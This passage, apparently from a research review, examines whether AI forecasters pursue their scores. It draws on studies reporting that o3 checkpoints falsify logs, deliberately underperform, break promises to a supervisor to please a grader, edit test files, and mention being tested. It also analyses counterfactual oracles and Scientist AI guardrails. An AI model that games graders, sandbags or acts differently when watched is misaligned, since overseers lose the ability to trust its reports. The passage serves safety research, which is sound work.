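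A habit triggered by familiar wording would be unlikely to survive translation into Brainfuck. However, the post considers the possibility that the model took such a conspicuous hint as the point of the exercise. In the comments, one reader argues that such open exploitation is what Carlsmith's reward-on-the-episode seeker would do, because a schemer would avoid exposing itself. One of the researchers replies that nobody can tell which of the two the model was. The model had not yet been trained against looking misaligned, so a schemer would have had little reason to hide its cheating. The model also often persuaded itself that the developers intended the exploit, or that nobody would notice.

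This difference matters for a predictor because a schemer would follow the scoring rule only while a good score helped it. The theorems would predict its forecasts only during that time.

Safety training changed the written reasoning unevenly. In a test where the model can falsify logs to avoid penalties, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent between the late checkpoint and the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. On an impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. On the quiz, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and deliberate underperformance from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that where metagaming and misaligned actions both fell, the model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing its metagaming down.

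The same uncertainty affects comparisons between released models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the safety organization Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. The newer model may detect tests less often or only mention them less often. Such remarks are rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding tool, and in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT.

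### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, is the most direct test so far of whether models follow their score. The researchers changed models' beliefs about their grader and watched what the models did, which avoids relying on written reasoning.

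They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer explicit loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show an AI system acting on it, so the copies have no behavior to imitate. Both copies then write code, and the measure is

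gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions),

where R is the share of programs that use comprehensions. A model that writes comprehensions out of habit has a gap of zero, since its habit is the same in both copies. A model that serves users has a negative gap, and one that follows the grader has a positive gap. (For averages over several features, the researchers use the difference in log-odds, which doesn't flatten out when a rate is already close to 0 or 100 per cent.)

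The opposed preferences solve a problem from early experiments. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents in which European law favored comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. A model can attribute any single preference to other parties in this way, so a shift toward the grader's preference might only mean that the model thinks users share it.

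Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works badly because models don't take it at face value. In transcripts the researchers selected, one model sided with users, reasoning that graders would reward this, and another interpreted the stated preference as a trap.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps correctly identified the party each version was trained to please. On three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users still slightly favored the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's lean toward the grader. That is plausible, but it makes the absolute size of a gap less trustworthy than a change in its size.

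They then tested four checkpoints from the o3 run on 14 sets of coding tasks, using three features of coding style. On average, the grader's lead over users, leadership and European law grew during the run. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to every authority. The grader's lead clearly grew on short problems and on tasks involving a promise, but results were mixed on two of the other main sets.

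Coding style is harmless, and a model might reasonably treat the grader's taste as evidence of good style, so a further experiment tested honesty instead. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. When the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time. When the documents swapped the two preferences, it broke its promise 9 per cent of the time. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent. Before seeing any documents, the late checkpoint had already broken its promise close to 87 per cent of the time, so its behavior changed because it believed that the grader rewards honesty. The test with falsified logs gave a similar pattern.

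The late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed the grader would reward, and this dependence grew as training continued. This is good evidence that the checkpoint was doing more than repeating habits.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where both learned to edit the test files. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the gap for comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that learned to edit tests. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them would not have changed whether the models chose comprehensions or loops. Rewarding one exploit apparently made at least the first model more attentive to graders in general.

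Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) as showing that rewarding behavior the developers didn't intend can make a model misaligned more broadly. They also say that "inoculation prompting", where the training prompt permits or requests the exploit, partly prevents this. If so, the effect of a reward depends on how the model understands the exploit when it receives the reward, as we would expect from Turner's account of reward. But attention to graders doesn't always come with broad misalignment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the Anthropic study's tests on the o3 run and found no misaligned behavior.

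Studies of models' internal activity give some independent support. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training, so the model was using that representation to score well at least some of the time.

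The trend over training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on so many documents may change a model in other ways, and models sometimes failed to recall the new beliefs while working, so a gap of zero could mean that the method had failed. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval as an end from one that pursues it as a means. The experiment doesn't test for the reward optimizer in Turner's prediction, because following a grader's preferences is different from tampering with the reward. The results do support the narrower claim that this checkpoint aims to pass the check on these tasks.

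### From agents to forecasters

An agent whose goal is to pass the check closely resembles the score maximizer in the theorems. But the models in these studies learned to act, mostly by writing code, and forecasters are trained differently, which weakens the comparison.

In coding, a program can often pass its tests without working, so a model that understands the tests can get a full score on a task it failed. A model trained on resolved forecasting questions has no such opportunity unless the recorded outcomes are wrong. Attending to the grader therefore increases its reward very little, although Højmark and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to encourage such attention because it increases reward under almost any reward function.

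However, many language-model forecasters start as general models already trained by reinforcement learning on other tasks. If that training produced a tendency to consider what the grader will reward, the tendency might carry over to forecasting. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input and make no claims beyond the inputs they tested, so their results don't settle whether the tendency carries over.

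Such a forecaster's behavior would also depend on how it thinks graders score forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the benchmark ForecastBench scores forecasts on unresolved questions against a human crowd's forecasts. A system can match the crowd by looking up its number, without forecasting anything. A model that pursued its score on these questions would report the crowd's number even when it believed something else. It would be dishonest even if its forecast influenced nothing, because the benchmark isn't applying a proper scoring rule to the outcome.

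Ranking forecasts by how close they came to the outcome can teach a model to exaggerate. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used this method with resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. A model wrote several lines of reasoning for each question, each ending in a forecast, and was fine-tuned on rankings of pairs of these. Its forecasts improved, but the rankings can still favour exaggeration. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecast of 0.90 ranks above 0.70 at least 70 per cent of the time, because it is closer whenever the event happens. A forecast of 1 ranks above 0.90 for the same reason. A model that always preferred the forecast that more often ranked higher would therefore forecast 1. Fine-tuning need not push a model that far, but any exaggeration it did cause would not come from the model influencing outcomes, since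 they were already settled.

Searches of recent papers found no experiment that tests whether a language-model forecaster adjusts its forecasts to get a better score when those forecasts can influence the outcome. The small learners of Krueger and colleagues and the simulated models of Hudson did affect what they had to predict, but neither experiment tested a language model that had learned to forecast real events.

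### The missing test

The method of Højmark and colleagues would adapt well to this question, because two strictly proper rules can reward the same honest report but opposite distortions. Suppose an "upward" rule has the slope g(p) = e^(2p) and a "downward" rule has the slope g(p) = −e^(−2p). Both slopes increase with p, so both rules are strictly proper. The ratio g/g′ is 1/2 for the upward rule and −1/2 for the downward rule.

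For the crowdfunding campaign, where f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p, the condition for the best report becomes

0.8p − 0.56 = 0.1 under the upward rule, and

0.8p − 0.56 = −0.1 under the downward rule.

A score maximizer would announce 0.825 if it believed the grader used the upward rule, and 0.575 if it believed the grader used the downward rule. The truthful forecast is 0.70 in both cases. Researchers could also ask for a sealed forecast, which no donor sees. The campaign's chance of success is then 0.65, and a score maximizer would report that number under either rule.

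| Predictor | Sealed, either rule | Published, upward rule | Published, downward rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful reporter | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Score maximizer | 0.65 | 0.825 | 0.575 |
| Consequence-blind | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Promoter | Unclear | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adds seven points out of habit | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Only the score maximizer's published forecast changes with the rule. A model that merely thought the grader liked high numbers would raise its sealed forecasts too, so the test needs both published and sealed forecasts. The documents that instill the belief should give the rule's formula without indicating which forecasts score best.

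The 25-point gap would be easy to detect. If a model's forecasts for the same campaign varied with a standard deviation of ten points, 20 samples under each rule would estimate the gap with a standard error of about three points. This test needs far less data than comparing average scores, which took some 50,000 campaigns, because it measures the forecasts directly.

A gap of zero would mean little if the model gave the truthful forecast only because it couldn't find a higher-scoring one. To check this, the researchers would have to ask it separately what the campaign's chance of success would be after various forecasts, and which forecast would get the highest expected score under each rule. They should also invent the campaigns, so that the model can't copy a forecast from a market.

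It would also help to test the same model before any fine-tuning, after general reinforcement learning, and after training on resolved forecasting questions. If the gap appeared after general reinforcement learning, the tendency would have come from training to act. It would be surprising if the gap appeared only after training on the forecasting questions, since the reward there favors accuracy alone. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* used a copy of the model fine-tuned on randomized outcomes as a control. The same control would be useful here because it shows how much of a change comes from fine-tuning itself.

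A site that already publishes forecasts could look for the same thing in its records. Under the quadratic rule, a score maximizer would give some campaigns of this kind a 76.7 per cent chance of success, but those campaigns would succeed only 71.3 per cent of the time. The site would need about 290 of them for the difference to reach twice its standard error. A consequence-blind predictor's forecasts would instead be too low. But a forecaster that exaggerates because of its training would look much like a score maximizer. To tell the two apart, the site would have to withhold a random half of the forecasts and check whether the exaggeration disappeared in that half.

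Base models, which have had only the initial training on text, need a different test. When asked for a forecast, a base model continues the document by predicting what the forecaster in it would write. A forecast of 0.767 might accurately predict what someone who exaggerates would write. The model's own forecasts are the probabilities it assigns to the next token. When the model generates text, these forecasts can influence the outcome because the next token is drawn from them.

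Suppose a base model was trained on records in which the word after a certain phrase is "north" half the time and "south" the other half. When the model generates such a record, any probability it gives to "north" is accurate, because "north" will appear with that probability (in the notation of the theorems, f(p) = p). A model that only continues the records would stay at 0.5. A score maximizer that could detect that it was generating the text would give one of the words a probability of 1, since the logarithmic score is highest when the outcome is certain, and it would do the same for every later word. Base models write varied text when engineers sample from them at full randomness, which is some evidence that they don't maximize their score in this way. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a score maximizer that couldn't detect that the text was its own would write varied text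 too. A test would first have to establish that the model can distinguish text it is generating from text it is only predicting.

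## What the incentive theorems can still be used for

No one has yet tested whether forecasting models pursue their scores. The people who build and rely on these models might still use the theorems to predict what a model will do, to decide what training should reward, or to work out what a model would do if it pursued its score. The objections to the theorems affect these uses very differently.

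### Prediction, specification and warning

If we use the theorems to predict behavior, they imply that the crowdfunding forecaster will announce 76.7 per cent when the honest figure is 70. Both main objections defeat this use, because other kinds of predictor fit the same records and, on Turner's account, training on those records doesn't favor choosing a report for its score. The prediction is reasonable when there is separate evidence that a forecaster does choose reports for their score. Such evidence would exist if its published reports changed with the rule it believed its grader used, or if engineers had built it to compare candidate forecasts by expected score.

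A developer can use the theorems as a specification to work out which forecasts a training method will strengthen. Policy-gradient training on published forecasts pushes the campaign forecast toward 0.767 regardless of the model's goal, because the training procedure itself maximizes the score. The theorems also show why the rule must be strictly proper even on fixed data, since other rules can reward exaggeration. Turner's objection doesn't affect this use, because he treats rewards as a schedule of updates. The objection that low loss doesn't determine the model's goal does limit it, because what training strengthened on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

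The warning is that if the newspaper's model pursued its score, it would announce that the bank run was certain. Neither objection affects this, because neither disputes what a score maximizer would do. The warning can also help a developer decide where to be careful. Under the quadratic rule, a score maximizer would misstate a forecast by at most half the strength of the forecast's influence, so the developer can concentrate on the few forecasts that influence their own outcomes. But the warning covers only the pursuit of score, and a design that would keep a score maximizer honest may do nothing about the promoter, which pursues successful campaigns.

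### Experts who want other things

Human experts don't care only about their scores either, and economists have used scoring rules on them for decades. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that the standard models assume an expert with no interest in the forecast beyond the score. An expert who also cares what the client decides has a clear incentive to misreport.

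The honesty theorem also holds for forecasters who value things other than the score, as long as they give the score some weight and can't affect those other things by changing the report. Suppose a human forecaster thinks a campaign has a 0.65 chance of success and values that success as much as b points of score. If the forecast stays sealed, the expected payoff from reporting p is S(p, 0.65) + 0.65b. The second term doesn't depend on p, so the forecaster does best by reporting 0.65 however large b is.

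Once the site publishes the forecast, the second condition fails. The payoff becomes S(p, f(p)) + b·f(p), and the best report is 0.767 + b/6, capped at 1. With b = 1, the forecaster announces 93 per cent. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* proposes rules that compensate experts for their stake in the decision. If the site knew b and subtracted it from the payment after each success, the report would fall to 0.767 but not to 0.70, because the forecaster could still make the campaign easier to predict.

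The comparison with trained models fails because the score must have some weight in the forecaster's choices, and in a trained model's choices that weight may be zero. An employer pays a forecaster in money, which the forecaster wanted before taking the job and can spend on other things. A model's score changes the model during training but usually does nothing for it afterward. An employer can also ask a forecaster about conflicts of interest and has a fair idea what they might be, whereas nobody can yet list what a large network might want.

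In another respect, models are easier to deal with than human experts, because researchers can run tests that an employer who doubts an expert cannot. They can put the same question to a thousand copies of a model, each with different beliefs about its grader, and they can examine the model's internal activity.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a design that removes the reward for influence. Before anyone reads the oracle's answer, a random event decides whether to hide it. If the answer stays hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper score. Otherwise the oracle gets zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

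R = I·S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if not. A reward maximizer can earn something only in the hidden cases, where its answer influences nobody. Its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. For the crowdfunding campaign this is 0.65, the same forecast as the consequence-blind predictor's.

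The incentive theorems model the oracle as an arbitrarily intelligent reward maximizer that would manipulate people into releasing it if release brought reward. This assumption was chosen on the grounds that a solution to the hardest case also covers the easy ones. But it is a worst case only for the oracle's intelligence. Assuming that the oracle pursues reward makes the problem easier, because reward is the one thing the designers control.

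The design becomes fragile if the oracle cares about something besides its score. Suppose the site hides one forecast in a hundred, and the forecaster values a success at b points, as before.

| Value of a success, b | Published and scored every time | Scored only in the hidden 1 per cent | Same, with the score multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.767 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | 0.749 | 0.651 |
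| 0.1 | 0.783 | 1.000 | 0.660 |
| 1 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.749 |

Because the score counts for so little on average, a slight interest in the campaign, worth a hundredth of a point, moves the report by ten percentage points. Multiplying the hidden scores by 100 corrects this only if the forecaster gives the score some weight. The promoter gives the score no weight, so it still reports 1 in every column.

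The same mechanism can also supply training data, and this use requires no assumption about the model's goals. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company's profit was a fixed number v if the forecast was hidden, and 0.7v plus 0.6 times the forecast if it was published. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after the network published a forecast of 6. The network learned only from cases where the forecast was hidden, and its error on those fell to zero. At that point, its published forecasts were still wrong by 30 per cent of v. A self-consistent forecast would have been 1.75v.

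Hudson and Treutlein note that such training can teach a model to forecast as if nobody will read its answer, even when that seems unlikely, because the hidden answers are ones people would normally have read. Historical records can't teach this. But training this way is slow and wastes many outcomes. Someone must also act in the hidden cases as they otherwise would. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work produces a useful answer only if doctors test the treatment when the answer stays hidden.

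Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that these answers describe the wrong world, because they assume that nobody reads them and the people who asked have read them. The site would announce 65 per cent, but 69 per cent of such campaigns would succeed. The objection is right about forecasts that people want to rely on as they stand, but it has less force for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes, someone who asks about future risks wants predictions that help prevent what they predict. A regulator who learns that a bank will probably fail if nobody acts can intervene.

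The paper also describes a variant in which the hiding happens only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so nobody has to hide real answers. This could suit a system if engineers wrote its planner and objective. It helps much less with a network if training didn't determine its goal.

The problem is harder with several oracles. Suppose two crowdfunding sites each use one, and donors read both. When the first site hides its forecast, donors still see the second site's forecast, p₂, so the first oracle's best answer is 0.56 + 0.2p₂. The same formula applies to the second oracle with the roles reversed, so the two answers are consistent only if both are 0.70. Although each oracle ignores its own influence, together they reach the fixed point that the design was meant to avoid. With two newspapers and the bank, they could reach 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9.

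Armstrong and O'Rourke anticipated part of this and warned against hiding one oracle's answer and then asking a second oracle the same question. Hiding all the answers to a question at once would work, but competing companies would have to coordinate, and users would have to avoid rephrasing the question and asking again. Hudson and Treutlein also consider an oracle that predicts a world in which it doesn't exist. People in that world would want an answer too, so they might build another oracle, bringing back the same problem. Predicting a world where nobody can build oracles would avoid this, but Hudson and Treutlein knew of no way to train an oracle to do that.

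Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design depends less on the oracle's motive, because the oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that people have already judged safe. If a site allowed only 60, 65, 70 and 75 per cent, the promoter could report at most 75. The protection is only as good as the judgment of whoever wrote the list, and answers that are safe individually may still be dangerous in combination.

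### Rules that keep reports near a fixed point

The exponential scoring rules of Oesterheld and colleagues leave the forecast public and penalize errors heavily, which lowers the score maximizer's report to 0.7125. They too can control a deployed model only if it pursues score. Training on them with policy gradients would move forecasts toward 0.7125 whether or not the model pursues score.

The main drawback of tuned rules is that they penalize errors very unevenly. A developer can usually avoid this by using the quadratic rule, under which ordinary gradient training on observed outcomes settles at 0.70. Tuned rules are therefore useful mainly where the training method itself rewards influence, and only for yes-or-no questions.

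Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that if a model reports fixed points, people could use it only for questions that have a single, desirable fixed point. That would avoid the bank's problem, but the client would need to know a lot about how the forecast affects the outcome, and their theorems assume the client doesn't know this.

### Forecasts that guide a choice

When a client uses forecasts to choose an action, the forecaster can gain by giving a falsely poor forecast for an action whose result is hard to predict. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that this incentive is unavoidable with a single forecaster if the client always takes the action that looks best and the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike. Hudson avoided the problem by having forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, and Yiling Chen and colleagues avoided it by changing how the client chooses.

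*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) sets out the model they used. The forecaster reports a table Q of probabilities for each outcome under each action, while the true table is P. The client takes action i with probability D_i(Q) and pays S_io(Q) if outcome o follows. The expected payment is

V(Q, P) = Σ_i D_i(Q) Σ_o P_io S_io(Q).

The forecaster's influence comes from D_i(Q). To remove it, the client gives every action a nonzero probability and divides an ordinary proper score by the probability of the action taken. This cancels D_i(Q) in V, leaving a sum of proper scores, one for each action. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses this method to score agents that learn.

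In the earlier example, the desired event has a probability of 0.5 under action A and 0.25 under B. Suppose the client takes the better-looking action 95 per cent of the time and the other action 5 per cent of the time. An honest forecaster then expects a score of 0.75 + 0.8125 = 1.5625. Falsely reporting 0.2 for A lowers the first term to 0.66 and the total to 1.4725, a loss of 0.09. Under the ordinary score, with the client always taking the better-looking action, the same lie raised the expected score by 0.06.

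The strongest criticism is that the client must sometimes take the action that looks worse. Here this lowers the chance of the event by only 1.25 percentage points on average, but a doctor couldn't give one patient in twenty a drug forecast to be dangerous. Taking that action less often reduces the harm but raises the multiplier, which is already 20 for an action taken 5 per cent of the time. The scores then vary so much that training on them becomes noisy.

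Random choice can expose a wrong forecast whatever the forecaster's motive. If the forecaster wrongly reports 0.2 for A and the client takes A one time in twenty, about 11 trials of A, or roughly 220 decisions, would usually expose the error. This would work even against a promoter that preferred B for reasons of its own.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer considered paying the forecaster according to how well the client does. Under one such rule, the forecaster recommends an action, reports its expected utility û, and is paid ûu − û²/2, where u is the utility the client actually gets. If an action's true expected utility is v, the best report is û = v, which earns v²/2 on average. The forecaster therefore expects 0.125 from recommending A and 0.031 from recommending B, so it has a reason to recommend the better action and to report that action's expected utility honestly.

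However, the rule gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome. This is harmless if the forecaster can influence the outcome only through the client's choice of action, but not if a public forecast also affects the result. If the rule is used to score the published crowdfunding forecast, with success as the utility, a forecaster that maximizes its score will announce 0.933. A model that did learn to pursue the client's recorded utility would also have a goal in the world, and might try to achieve it by means other than good advice.

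*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats random choice, compensation, fixed points and zero-sum scores as interchangeable ways to obtain an outcome for scoring that the forecaster can't manipulate through its report. This usefully describes what the methods share as specifications, but it leaves open whether the forecaster pursues the resulting score.

### A predictor with no stake in the answer

The Scientist AI program, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues began to describe in 2025, aims to train a predictor that has no stake in what happens, rather than to improve the incentives of a predictor that seeks a high score. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account.

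The first step is to rewrite the training data so that "the campaign will succeed" becomes "the organizer wrote on 3 May that the campaign will succeed". Measurements, proofs and program outputs stay as they are. The predictor must then explain why people wrote what they wrote, partly by estimating whether it was true. Bengio and colleagues hope this will keep the predictor from adopting the goals of the people described in its training data. They intend to train it from scratch instead of starting with an existing language model. They list requirements for the rewriting step but don't specify how to carry it out.

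Training moves the predictor toward the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed body of evidence. Strict propriety serves as a specification of this target, since only the posterior minimizes the loss. No training signal, including the choice of which saved copy to keep, may depend on what the predictor's answers cause after deployment. The predictor still learns to answer questions about those effects, such as how likely the campaign is to succeed if the site publishes 0.70.

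Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, then selects the forecast to publish. For the campaign, it would query the predictor for the chance of success under different published forecasts and find that 0.70 stays accurate once published. For the bank, it would find three such forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and could select 0.1 under a written rule that favors less harm. The selection would then depend on a rule that people can inspect instead of on the scoring rule.

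The scaffold also uses the predictor as a guardrail. It withholds a forecast if publishing that forecast would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set threshold, compared with publishing nothing. Suppose the bank would have a 20 per cent chance of a run if no forecast were published. Publishing 0.9 would raise the log-odds by about 3.6 and publishing 0.6 by about 1.8, so a threshold of 0.5 would block both.

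Heitzig worries that any choice among fixed points could let a capable system favor outcomes it likes. He proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities determined by a mathematical rule. In simple cases, the set runs from the probability with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there, so the site would announce "between 65 and 70 per cent". His alternative rule includes every fixed point. For the bank, that range would run from at least 0.1 to 0.9, which removes the choice but gives depositors very little information. Heitzig presents his proposal as a complement to Scientist AI, where it could replace human judgment in the scaffold's choice.

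#### What the safety theorem requires

Bengio and colleagues don't assume that the predictor wants a high score, or that it wants anything. Their safety theorem is instead about which predictors training produces. It compares predictors with nearly equal loss and bounds the probability of ending up with a dangerous one:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The bound follows from simple algebra if C is finite, so the argument depends on how small R and C are. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either in practice.

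One criticism is that a predictor could learn a goal of its own that fits the training data, as the promoter does. One reply is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors, which few predictors would make by chance. In one illustration, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot causes serious harm only if it misjudges 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes each error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

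Critics say that the theorem doesn't assume errors are independent, but the illustration does, and a goal would make them dependent. The promoter, for example, exaggerates ten thousand forecasts for a single reason. The relevant share is the share of predictors with that disposition, which could be far larger than the calculation suggests. This is the same dispute as the one over counting arguments, except that here the count is used to argue for safety.

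Their better reply is that training must include questions about harm and about the effects of published answers. The promoter and the truthful reporter have the same loss on past campaigns, but a predictor that misstated the effects of publication would have a higher loss on the added questions. However, nobody can compute the exact posterior for these questions, so the training signal has to come largely from consistency with other estimates. A model that could recognize deployment might also answer correctly in training and falsely once deployed.

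*Using predictors in corrigible systems* makes a related argument about an idealized predictor with no goal beyond the next token. If the predictor tried to steer, its predictions would be biased, and the ideal rules out such bias. But the paper acknowledges that the ideal must also rule out choosing among equally accurate self-fulfilling predictions, which would not show up as bias.

Bengio and colleagues try to express indifference to consequences as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely under the prior and differ only in the results of future coin flips, swapping them should make no difference to training. In their example, a point moves left or right along a line, and any forecast that gives a move to the right a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 makes itself true. A predictor that treats left and right as mirror images can't pull the point toward +5 from both sides, though they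 note that it could still pull the point toward zero. The mirror symmetry would also let it push the point away from zero by forecasting 0.75 on the right and 0.25 on the left. A score maximizer would prefer this because it makes each step easier to predict. Ruling this out takes further symmetries, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how many a real system would have.

#### The predictor as a guard

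*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) criticizes the plan to use a Scientist AI as a guardrail for a more powerful agent. It uses results about computation to argue that such a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt. It adds that if the Scientist AI were as capable as the agent, it would be unclear why anyone should use the untrusted agent.

Bengio and colleagues place adversarial prompts outside the scope of their theorem, so the criticism doesn't contradict it, but it does limit how far a guardrail can be relied on. *AI Safety* (2026) argues more modestly that the predictor should be one of several partly independent safeguards. This is reasonable for an imperfect filter, but it also means the safety of the whole system would no longer rest on the predictor's honesty alone.

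The theorem covers a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave systems of interacting predictors to future work. If two newspapers each used a predictor to make forecasts about the same bank, each predictor would have to predict what the other would publish, as the counterfactual oracles do. Even if each scaffold followed its own written rule, it would also need the other's rule to determine which forecasts would remain accurate.
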